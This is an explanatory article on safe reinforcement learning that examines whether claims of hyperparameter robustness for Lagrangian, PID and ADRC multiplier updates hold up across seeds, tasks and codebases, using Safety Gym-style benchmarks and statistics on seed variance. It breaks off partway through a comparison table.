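# Do hyperparameter robustness claims in safe reinforcement learning hold up across seeds, tasks and codebases?

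## Background: training under a cost limit, and the benchmarks used to test it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit.

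A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The adjustment rule has its own hyperparameters, which are settings a researcher fixes before training starts. Papers that propose new adjustment rules often report that results depend little on these settings. A handful of training runs can't easily confirm this, because results also vary with the task, the software and chance.

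### The constrained problem

OpenAI's 2019 post *Safety Gym*, which announced the benchmark of the same name, illustrates training under a cost limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that this is needed because nobody can check before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may yield an agent that learns nothing.

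The standard formal description is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, and a limit d. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

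where J(π) is the expected return, meaning the average total reward in an episode, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a step costs 1 if anything unsafe happens in it and 0 otherwise, and d is 25. The agent may therefore spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. The limit binds the average only, so an agent whose episodes alternate between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 satisfies it exactly. Nor does the basic formula cover the policies that the agent passes through on the way to the final one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set a harder target, in which every intermediate policy should ideally respect the limit too.

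### The multiplier and its two update rules

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the λ that minimises it. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π). λ therefore acts as a penalty weight, with each unit of cost cancelling λ units of return. If λ = 2, a shortcut that gains 3 units of reward raises this objective if it adds 1 unit of cost (3 − 2 = 1) and lowers it if it adds 2 (3 − 4 = −1). Minimising over λ increases the weight when cost exceeds the limit, because the bracket is then positive and a larger λ lowers L. When cost is below the limit, a smaller λ lowers L, so the weight decreases.

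λ is the exchange rate between reward and cost, so its proper value depends on their units. Stooke and colleagues point out that if every reward in a task becomes ten times larger, the best policy stays the same, but λ must also grow tenfold to produce it.

The ordinary update takes a small step on λ after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate, and J_C is the average cost just measured. Suppose d = 25, η = 0.02, λ starts at 0, and three successive batches have average costs of 75, 45 and 20.

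| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | λ under the ordinary rule | λ with a proportional term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 |

At the second update, the multiplier λ still rises even though the cost has already fallen by 40%, because the ordinary rule adds up past violations. λ therefore peaks only when cost has come down to the limit, and the large penalty then drives cost well below it. λ then falls until the agent takes risks again, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control. Stooke and colleagues observed its typical oscillation in training, with cost and λ a quarter of a cycle apart.

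The choice of η affects both reward and safety. With η = 0.2, the same three costs would give λ values of 10, 14 and 13, and reward would have little influence on the agent's training. With η = 0.002, they would give 0.10, 0.14 and 0.13, and violations could continue for a long time. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, says that a large initial λ or learning rate can lead to low reward and a small one to broken constraints, and it therefore calls Lagrangian algorithms sensitive to their hyperparameters.

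The PID Lagrangian replaces the single accumulated term with three:

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current violation, J_C − d. I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight these proportional, integral and derivative terms, whose initials give the method its name. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary rule, with K_I in place of η.

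The last column of the table uses K_P = K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0. λ jumps to 2.0 at the first violation and is already falling at the second update, while cost is still above the limit. In real training the costs would differ between the two columns, since λ changes the policy that produces them. The derivative term can act even earlier, raising λ while cost is climbing but still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that the added terms damp the oscillations and make results more robust to the choice of K_I.

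The method also divides the objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ inflates the whole objective and can make the policy change abruptly. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 14 cost has about 93% of the weight.

### PPO, its main settings, and what one run yields

The multiplier only sets the objective. A separate algorithm updates the policy, which in practice is a neural network. In this field that algorithm is very often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the average action in that situation. It then makes several passes over this batch of data, raising the probability of actions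 with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others, before collecting fresh data with the new policy.

Several passes over one batch make good use of the data but can push the policy much too far. PPO guards against this with its clip setting, ε. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each action PPO maximises

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

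where the clip function replaces any r outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearer end of it. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.30 earns credit for rising to 0.36 and nothing for rising further. A bad one earns credit for falling to 0.24. A smaller ε thus means more cautious updates. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial page, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range. The clip removes an incentive and does not fence the policy in: as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts it, clipping is neither a hard limit on the update nor a safety guarantee.

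The clipping setting ε made some difference even in its first tests. Schulman and colleagues ran seven simulated robot tasks three times each and obtained average normalised scores of 0.76 with ε at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other penalty on large updates, the score was −0.39.

PPO's other important setting here is the entropy coefficient, which affects exploration. The agent tries new things only because its policy is partly random, and this randomness usually shrinks during training, which can leave the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour. An entropy bonus counters this by adding a term to the objective that grows with the policy's randomness. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the effect as a search for a policy that succeeds at the task while acting as randomly as possible. The coefficient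 sets the weight of the bonus, from zero, which removes it, to very high values, which make the agent pursue randomness rather than the task.

PPO-Lagrangian applies PPO to the penalised objective and changes λ using the ordinary update. OmniSafe documents 23 settings for the algorithm and four for the multiplier, one of which is the cost limit. A sweep over the multiplier's settings, in which runs differ only in those values, therefore leaves most of the settings unchanged.

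Two runs with identical settings can end differently if their random seeds differ. The seed is the starting number from which software generates a long, fixed sequence of random numbers. It typically determines the network's initial weights, the layout of the simulated world, the actions sampled and the order in which the algorithm works through its data. With the same seed and code, a run can repeat exactly, as it did when *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, reran three of its seeds. A new seed gives the agent different early experiences, and because the agent gathers its own training data, small early differences can grow.

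A training run produces a curve for return and a curve for cost, and usually a final value of each. Ray and colleagues add the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, because two agents with equally safe final policies may have caused very different amounts of harm while learning. They also rank any agent whose final cost exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of return. All of these numbers are estimates from a finite set of episodes, so they contain some noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance between seeds for an agent with a memory network and 37% for one without, so most of the variance reflected real differences between seeds.

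### Benchmarks and libraries

Comparing methods requires shared tasks and code. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with three simulated robots (the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each robot and task pair has two difficulty levels, which makes 18 environments with constraints. Nine more environments have no unsafe elements and are used for debugging. OpenAI also released a set of algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian.

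PointGoal1 is the simplest of the 18 and a typical navigation task. The Point robot has one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, and it senses its surroundings through a simplified lidar. It earns a small reward for each movement towards a green circle and a bonus for entering the circle, which then reappears elsewhere. The floor is scattered with hazards, which are flat circles that the robot can drive through without resistance. The quickest route often crosses a hazard, but each step inside one adds 1 to the cost. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a path.

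Such limits greatly reduce return. In Ray and colleagues' tests, averaged over the 18 environments with three seeds each, PPO-Lagrangian achieved 24% of the return of PPO without a limit, and its cost above the limit was 2.6% of PPO's. On the Doggo tasks, its average return was almost zero.

Safety Gym depended on an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on a current version of MuJoCo and added robots, camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and velocity tasks. It came with SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each in its own file.

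In the velocity task SafetyAntVelocity-v1, Ant, a four-legged body with eight actuated joints, earns reward mainly for moving forwards. Each step at a speed above 2.62 metres per second incurs a cost of 1. The task has no obstacles. The ant has to learn to walk, and then to keep its speed just below the threshold. The cost limit of 25 in 1,000 steps lets it exceed the threshold occasionally.

OmniSafe, from the same group at Peking University, is a library of dozens of algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and a PID version of PPO, that run on Safety-Gymnasium's tasks. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, presented it as a replacement for OpenAI's 2019 code, which nobody had maintained and relied on an obsolete version of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024.

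*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the four projects and provides both tasks and algorithms. It is written in JAX, a framework that can run both simulation and learning on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, eight robot bodies and seven safe reinforcement learning methods, again including both PPO-Lagrangian and the PID variant. Its theory bounds a discounted cost, in which later steps count for less, but the reported figures are undiscounted episode totals, compared with the usual limit of 25.

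Some of CRAX's tasks are adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, but tasks with the same name can differ. CRAX's Point Goal has denser hazards and assigns a higher cost the deeper the robot goes into one. In a sample episode at the easiest level, PPO without a cost limit drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained method drove around most of them and reached 31. The ant velocity task is a closer match. With 2 million training steps and ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian's return settled near 3,000 and its cost oscillated around 25, both in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's code.

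The main advantage of CRAX is speed. Testing five values of one setting on eight tasks with ten seeds each takes 400 runs, which took a long time on older simulators. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on a single GPU, compared with close to a year for the equivalent work in Safety-Gymnasium.

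## What a robustness claim says, and what it assumes

Researchers who propose a new multiplier update usually test its robustness with a hyperparameter sweep, and call the method robust if the results look good enough. "Robust" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Four claims that share a word

Take as the result of a training run the share of episodes in which cost exceeds the limit, so that lower is better.

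Flatness means the result changes little as a hyperparameter varies over some range. A flatness claim is incomplete unless it states the range and how much change counts as little. Dominance means every value tried gives a better result than a baseline method. Transfer means one value gives acceptable results on many tasks. Scale invariance means multiplying every reward in a task by a constant does not change the results.

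The invented numbers below show that the first three can differ completely. The baseline breaks the limit in 50% of episodes on each task, and a rate of 20% or less counts as acceptable.

| Method | Task 1, at gains 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | Task 2, at the same gains | Only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 60% | Flatness |
| B | 22%, 30%, 45% | 45%, 30%, 22% | Dominance |
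| C | 70%, 10%, 70% | 70%, 10%, 70% | Transfer |

Method A's performance does not change with the gain, and it is worse than the baseline everywhere. Method B always beats the baseline, but a poor choice of gain doubles its violations, and no gain makes it acceptable on either task. Method C works on both tasks at a gain of 0.1, so it needs no tuning if that value is known, but it does worse than the baseline when the gain is off by a factor of ten.

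Scale invariance is another separate property. If method B were scale-invariant, multiplying all rewards by ten would leave its row unchanged, but the row would still not be flat. Conversely, a method might be flat for gains between 0.01 and 1 but fail when rewards are a thousand times larger, because the useful gains would also be a thousand times larger.

Which claim matters depends on the user. Someone with a new task and no time for tuning needs transfer. Someone who can run a coarse search benefits from flatness, because a rough guess will then give close to the best result. Dominance helps a user choose between two methods, provided the baseline was fair. Scale invariance removes one reason for retuning.

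### The PID Lagrangian experiments

Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude at proportional gains K_P of 0, 0.25 and 1. At K_P = 0 the method is the ordinary Lagrangian update, so the baseline went through the same sweep as the new method. They used four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. Each point in their plots averages four runs.

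Their measure of safety adds up the violations over the whole of training:

C = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d),

where k counts the updates. For the costs of 75, 45 and 20 in the earlier worked example, with a limit of 25, it is 50 + 20 + 0 = 70. A safe batch can't cancel an unsafe one, so an agent whose cost oscillates around the limit gets a bad score even if its average is exactly right. The sum grows with the length of training and depends on the limit, which rules out comparisons between tasks. It also ignores reward: an agent that never moved could score zero. Stooke and colleagues therefore plotted final return against it for DoggoGoal2.

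Below K_I = 0.1, adding the proportional term clearly reduced the summed violation on all four tasks. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. The ordinary update could therefore also control cost if K_I was large enough, but it lost return. With proportional control on DoggoGoal2, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1, which gives a usable range of about three orders of magnitude.

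To see why a large K_I hurts return, they compared three controllers on DoggoButton1, two with K_I = 0.001 (one with the proportional term and one without) and one with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term. Setting K_I to 0.1 removed the oscillations in cost, but cost's share of the objective, λ/(1 + λ), swung between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and the agent had little chance to learn steadily from reward. With K_I = 0.001 and the proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady despite the noise, and the agent could learn from reward at every update.

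These experiments support dominance below K_I = 0.1 over a baseline that had the same choice of K_I. They also support flatness in K_I, but only within limits, which show up as a fall in return. They provide much less evidence about the method's other settings. They tested only two values of K_P above zero, a factor of four apart. The derivative gain K_D was tested separately and was not part of the sweep. The controller also smooths its inputs with moving averages, using a coefficient of 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term, and the derivative compares costs 15 updates apart. The full method therefore has five more settings than the ordinary update: two gains, two smoothing coefficients and a delay. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes PID control as reducing oscillations but adding hyperparameters to tune. Stooke and colleagues chose the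 gains by hand, and they present this as a sign that the method is easy to use.

The sweep also used only one constraint at a time. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tried similar gains on tasks with several constraints, such as staying inside a boundary while keeping speed between a minimum and a maximum. They tested K_P at 0.25 and 1, K_I at five powers of ten from 0.0001 to 1, and K_D at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Training was stable only in a narrow range around K_I = 0.001, and they conclude that the robustness reported in 2020 can weaken when constraints interact. They attribute this to the way a Lagrangian method adds all the weighted costs into one signal, so that constraints reinforce each other when they push the policy the same way and partly cancel when they push it in opposite directions. Lim and Yoo were promoting an alternative to Lagrangian methods, but the mechanism is plausible and the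 2020 results don't contradict it.

Stooke and colleagues examined scale invariance separately. They multiplied the rewards of PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10 without changing the controller, and training changed dramatically. With integral control, multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten. For example, K_I = 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10 behaved like K_I = 0.01 with the original rewards and K_I = 0.001 with rewards divided by 10.

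Their remedy multiplies the cost part of each policy update by

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises a quantity fastest, and its length measures how fast.) If rewards become ten times larger, ∇J becomes ten times longer and so does β. Both parts of the update then grow by the same factor, and their balance stays as it was. At λ = 1 reward and cost have equal influence whatever their units. With this correction, the training curves at the three reward scales nearly coincided, and on the harder DoggoGoal2 they were also roughly the same.

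This is good evidence for scale invariance, partly because the algebra predicts the result, but it isn't evidence for flatness. The curves coincided across reward scales for a given controller, and a different K_I could still produce different curves. The two claims are linked, though, because multiplying rewards by ten acts like dividing the gains by ten. A method whose results stay flat when all its gains change together by a factor of ten will therefore also tolerate a tenfold change in rewards. A sweep of K_I alone can't show this, because K_P and K_D would have to change too.

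### The ADRC-Lagrangian sweeps

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the view that PID gains are fragile and rarely carry over between tasks. They replace PID control with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that treats everything unpredictable about a system as a single disturbance, estimates it from measurements, and cancels it.

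The method makes two changes. Instead of holding the agent to the limit d from the start, it uses a moving target r that begins at the agent's current cost and approaches d smoothly. If cost is neither rising nor falling at the start, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (J_C(0) − d)(1 + c_r t) e^(−c_r t),

where J_C(0) is the initial cost and the setting c_r determines how quickly the target tightens. With an initial cost of 75 and a limit of 25, the target after 50 updates is about 27 if c_r = 0.1 and about 39 if c_r = 0.05. The multiplier then follows

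λ = k_ap e + k_ad ė + f̂ − r̈,

with negative values set to zero. Here e = J_C − r is the gap between cost and target, ė is its rate of change, f̂ is the estimated disturbance, and r̈ corrects for the curve of the target.

Written out in full, this is a PID rule with a moving target. Its integral gain is ω k_ap, where ω is the speed at which the disturbance estimate adapts. If ω stays the same, a hundredfold change in k_ap therefore changes the integral gain a hundredfold. In practice, the method computes ω during training from a stability bound, which the authors present as a way to avoid trial-and-error tuning.

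They tested the three remaining settings on RacecarGoal, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated racing car drives to goals among hazards. They used PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The table gives the violation rate, the percentage of all training episodes in which cost exceeded 25.

| Setting and values | Algorithm | Violation rates, in the same order | PID baseline | Ordinary baseline |
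|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_ap: 1, 0.1, 0.01 | PPO | 70.0, 33.1, 20.4 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
| k_ad: 1, 0.1, 0.01 | TRPO | 28.6, 38.3, 39.1 | 44.6 | 87.3 |
| c_r: 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | TRPO | 34.0, 29.1, 31.3, 40.7, 38.5 | 44.6 | 87.3 |
| c_r: 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | PPO | 34.4, 33.1, 52.9, 49.0, 62.8 | 79.3 | 84.4 |

Every ADRC value is lower than both baselines. Zhang and colleagues write that all values of c_r "outperform the baseline, demonstrating robustness to parameter variations", and they draw a similar conclusion about the two gains. These results show dominance over the baselines but not flatness across settings. Across k_ap, the violation rate varies from 20% to 70%, and the average cost during training varies from 15.4 to 39.9, which is far above the limit. A user who picked k_ap = 1 would beat both baselines but still break the limit in more than two thirds of episodes.

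The authors apply a stricter standard to PID control. In an appendix, they vary its derivative gain on CarPush, a box-pushing task, and call the method highly sensitive because violation rates range from 50.6% to 99.8%. That is a spread of 49 percentage points, compared with 50 across k_ap on RacecarGoal. The tasks and gains differ, so the two methods can't be compared directly, but the similar spreads suggest that "robust" and "sensitive" here depend more on where the baseline sits than on how much the results vary.

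These comparisons kept each baseline at one configuration. PID control used K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, and the ordinary update used a learning rate of 0.035. The appendix on CarPush shows that the choice of configuration matters at least somewhat. Raising K_D from 0.01 to 1 lowered PID control's violation rate from 67.3% to 50.6%, although average cost was about the same (34.7 and 35.3). Stooke and colleagues had avoided this problem for K_I by sweeping it for both methods.

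The appendices also extend the ADRC sweeps to CarPush, where the method does not beat the baselines at every setting. With PPO and k_ap = 1, it broke the limit in 86% of episodes, compared with 67% for PID control and 46% for the ordinary update. With TRPO and c_r = 0.05, the rate was 46%, compared with 38% for PID control and 44% for the ordinary update. When k_ad varied over a hundredfold range with PPO, however, the rate stayed between 15% and 16%, far below both baselines. So the method may well be robust to k_ad on this task, though it is clearly not robust to k_ap.

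Other numbers in the CarPush sweep are harder to believe. As c_r rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps, PPO's violation rate goes from 45% to 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. It's hard to see why the speed of a moving target would alternately lower and raise the violation rate, so chance is the simpler explanation.

Each result in the sweep tables very probably comes from a single run. The tables, which are in the main text, show no spread and don't give the number of seeds, and the appendices don't give it either. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds for their main results and three for a comparison with other safe algorithms. A training run of 4 million steps contains 4,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the violation rate of a single run must be a multiple of 0.025%. Every violation rate in the sweeps matches such a multiple after rounding, but many of the five-seed averages do not.

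Single runs would also account for an unexplained discrepancy in the paper. In the main results, PPO with ADRC has a violation rate of 47.08% ± 21.58 on RacecarGoal over five seeds. In the sweep and ablation tables, what appears to be the same configuration has a rate of 33.08%. If that figure came from one run, the run was better than average. The PID baseline's rate was higher in the sweeps, at 79.25% compared with 72.30% over five seeds. ADRC's advantage over PID is therefore 46 points in the sweeps but 25 in the main results, and with this much spread, five seeds may be too few to establish even the 25-point advantage.

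At least one appendix table contains an error as well. In the larger version of the k_ap sweep, PPO's results on RacecarGoal at 0.1 and 0.01 are identical to TRPO's. The main text's values for those two PPO runs appear in the appendix under TRPO on CarPush, so someone probably misplaced the rows. The main-text values are more likely to be correct, since one of them, 33.08%, also appears for PPO in the c_r tables.

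### Evidence that Lagrangian methods are sensitive

Four years earlier, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had come to the opposite conclusion about multiplier methods in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. They compared five safe algorithms, two of which use a learned multiplier. One is an ordinary Lagrangian method. The other, feasible actor-critic, trains a second neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for every state. Both learn from stored past experience, unlike PPO, and the goal was an agent that causes no cost, rather than one that stays within a budget of 25.

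They varied the multiplier's learning rate for the ordinary method on a speed-limit task and for feasible actor-critic in a driving simulator, and in both cases the results depended heavily on it. Oscillations in λ disturbed the learning curves, and a higher learning rate could degrade performance dramatically, especially for the method that uses a network of multipliers. Zhang and colleagues (2022) recommend a multiplier that learns far more slowly than the policy, and in their experiments its learning rate was 0.00001, one thirtieth of the policy's. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the effectiveness of Lagrangian methods depends on the choice of the multiplier.

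This conflicts less with the 2020 results than it seems to. Stooke and colleagues also found that the ordinary update was sensitive and that performance suffered when the multiplier moved too fast. But a slow multiplier prolongs violations, and their proportional term helped at exactly the low values of K_I that make the multiplier slow. The two studies suggest that reducing early violations with the ordinary update means accepting less stability and lower return, and that proportional control eases this tradeoff. Neither study shows that a PID Lagrangian is insensitive to its remaining settings.

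Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose a method that uses a fixed penalty factor, κ, instead of a learned multiplier, and then corrects any action that still looks unsafe. They report that results barely change once κ is large enough, and they use a value of 5. If κ is too small, cost may never come down. This one-sided robustness can still be very useful, because a user who is unsure can choose a large value. Zhang and colleagues still recommend a grid search for better performance.

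In each of these papers, the method reported as robust was the authors' own. The 2020 paper reported that PID control was robust and the ordinary update was sensitive. The 2022 paper reported that a fixed penalty was robust and Lagrangian methods were sensitive. The 2026 paper reported that ADRC was robust and PID control was highly sensitive. These findings could all be true, since the authors varied different settings on different tasks. But authors know their own method best and have the most reason to find good settings for it.

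### From a sweep to a general claim

A sweep is a finite set of training runs, covering certain values of certain hyperparameters on certain tasks in one codebase, summarized in a few numbers. The claim that a method is robust to its hyperparameters is much broader. Inferring it from a sweep requires six premises, which the following sections test in this order.

1. **The differences exceed seed variance.** An advantage over the baseline has to be larger than the spread among runs that differ only in their seed. Flatness makes a different demand: there must be enough runs for a real difference between settings to show up, because two noisy averages can agree by accident.

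2. **The tasks are representative.** PPO with k_ap = 1 beat both baselines on RacecarGoal and lost to both on CarPush. A sweep on the first task alone would have given no hint of the second result. Transfer depends on this premise most directly, but so does any claim of flatness or dominance that leaves out the name of the task.

3. **The settings held fixed do not interact with those varied.** Stooke and colleagues kept PPO's clip setting at 0.1 and the policy's learning rate at 0.0001 while they varied K_I. Both help to determine how quickly the policy reacts to a change in λ, and a controller that suits a slow policy may be wrong for a fast one.

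4. **The baseline was tuned as well.** Dominance means little if the new method had several chances and the baseline had one. A claim of pure flatness doesn't need this premise, because it involves no baseline.

5. **The result does not depend on the codebase.** Two implementations can give the same name to settings that do different things. Stooke and colleagues scaled costs by one tenth and smoothed the controller's inputs, so K_I = 0.01 may have another effect in a library that handles costs differently.

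6. **The summary hides no failures.** An average over four runs can conceal one that went badly wrong, and a safety score can improve because the agent has stopped pursuing its task. A measure can also reach its ceiling. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied PID control's derivative gain on CarButton, the violation rate stayed between 99.8% and 99.9%, which looks like almost perfect flatness. Over the same runs, average cost ranged from 68 to 114.

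## Seed variance: how many runs it takes to tell two settings apart

A sweep supports a robustness claim only if its results reflect the settings rather than chance variation between runs. Runs with identical settings can produce very different results, yet Stooke and colleagues averaged four runs per setting and the ADRC sweeps very probably used one. The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs and on the size of the difference to be detected.

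### Where the variance comes from

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the variance between seeds to the network's initial weights and the environment. Random exploration adds to this variance, and Lagrangian methods can add more through a feedback loop. If the agent meets many hazards early in a run, the measured cost is high, which raises the multiplier λ. The higher λ changes the policy and therefore the data that the agent collects next.

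Fixing the seed does not always remove the variance. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the total. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a difference matters once it changes the agent's action, because the two runs then see different data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code that forces repeatable operations, but warns that it can slow training and may not cover every operation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined sources of nondeterminism one at a time, whereas most studies change the seed and measure the combined effect.

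In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared them as if they came from two algorithms. A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference. One split can't show how often this happens, but it shows that two five-run averages can look like results from different methods when only the seeds differ.

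### Training seeds and evaluation episodes

Chance enters a reported result twice. The training seed affects which policy a run produces, and the evaluation episodes affect how accurately researchers measure that policy. With n training runs and m independent evaluation episodes per run, the uncertainty of the average is roughly

SE² = σ²_seed / n + σ²_episode / (n m),

where SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. σ²_seed is the variance between policies from different seeds, and σ²_episode is the variance between episodes of one policy. More episodes shrink only the second term.

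In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added a reward to PPO-Lagrangian from CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a text description. They trained ten agents on the hardest of three settings in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and tested each for 50 episodes. Their main measure was the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with a cost above 100, which is four times the limit. It averaged 19.4% but ranged from 6% to 40% across agents.

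Treating the 500 episodes as independent results would give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while treating the ten agents as the independent results gives 3.0. If the episodes were independent, about a third of the variance between the ten measured rates would come from testing each agent on only 50 episodes. In that case, testing the same agents on unlimited episodes would lower the standard error to about 2.4, while doubling the number of agents would lower it to 2.1. Tetteh and Fleming therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole training runs.

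Each violation rate in the ADRC experiments covers about 4,000 training episodes, so episode noise is very small and almost all the spread is between runs.

### From a spread to an interval

Let x̄ be the average of n runs and s their standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically lie from the average. The standard error of x̄ is s/√n. A 95% confidence interval is

x̄ ± t · s/√n,

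where t depends on n. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. The multiplier t is large for small n because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation as well as of the average.

| Runs | t | Half-width, in standard deviations | Half-width if s = 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 225 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 62 |
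| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 40 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 18 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 12 |

For a percentage, which can't leave the range from 0 to 100, an interval of ±225 points carries no information at all.

Welch's test compares two averages without assuming that both methods have the same spread. It divides the difference by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

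The cutoff for t comes from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data stands behind the two spreads, are

ν = (v₁ + v₂)² / ( v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1) ), with v = s²/n for each method.

With five runs each, ν lies between 4 and 8, depending on how unequal the spreads are. The test assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful when a few runs fail completely. An exact permutation test avoids this assumption by comparing the observed difference with the differences produced by every possible way of dividing the runs into two groups. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that three runs against three can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, however large the difference.

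### Two comparisons from the ADRC results

Zhang and colleagues (2026) report their main results over five seeds as an average ± a second number, which they never define. These formulas apply only if that number is a standard deviation. On RacecarGoal, PPO with PID control has a violation rate of 72.30 ± 24.96. The 24.96 can't be a standard error, because the standard deviation would then be 56 points, and five percentages that average 72.3 can't have a standard deviation above 44.

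The row for another algorithm gives 2.24 ± 5.01, and the second number is √5 times the first. The usual standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, is exactly √5 times the mean when four of five runs have no violations and the fifth has them all. A few other rows fit the version that divides by n. If the reported values were computed that way, the intervals below would be about 12% wider.

| Comparison | PID | ADRC | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
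|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 72.30 ± 24.96 | 47.08 ± 21.58 | 25.2 | 14.8 | −9 to 59 |
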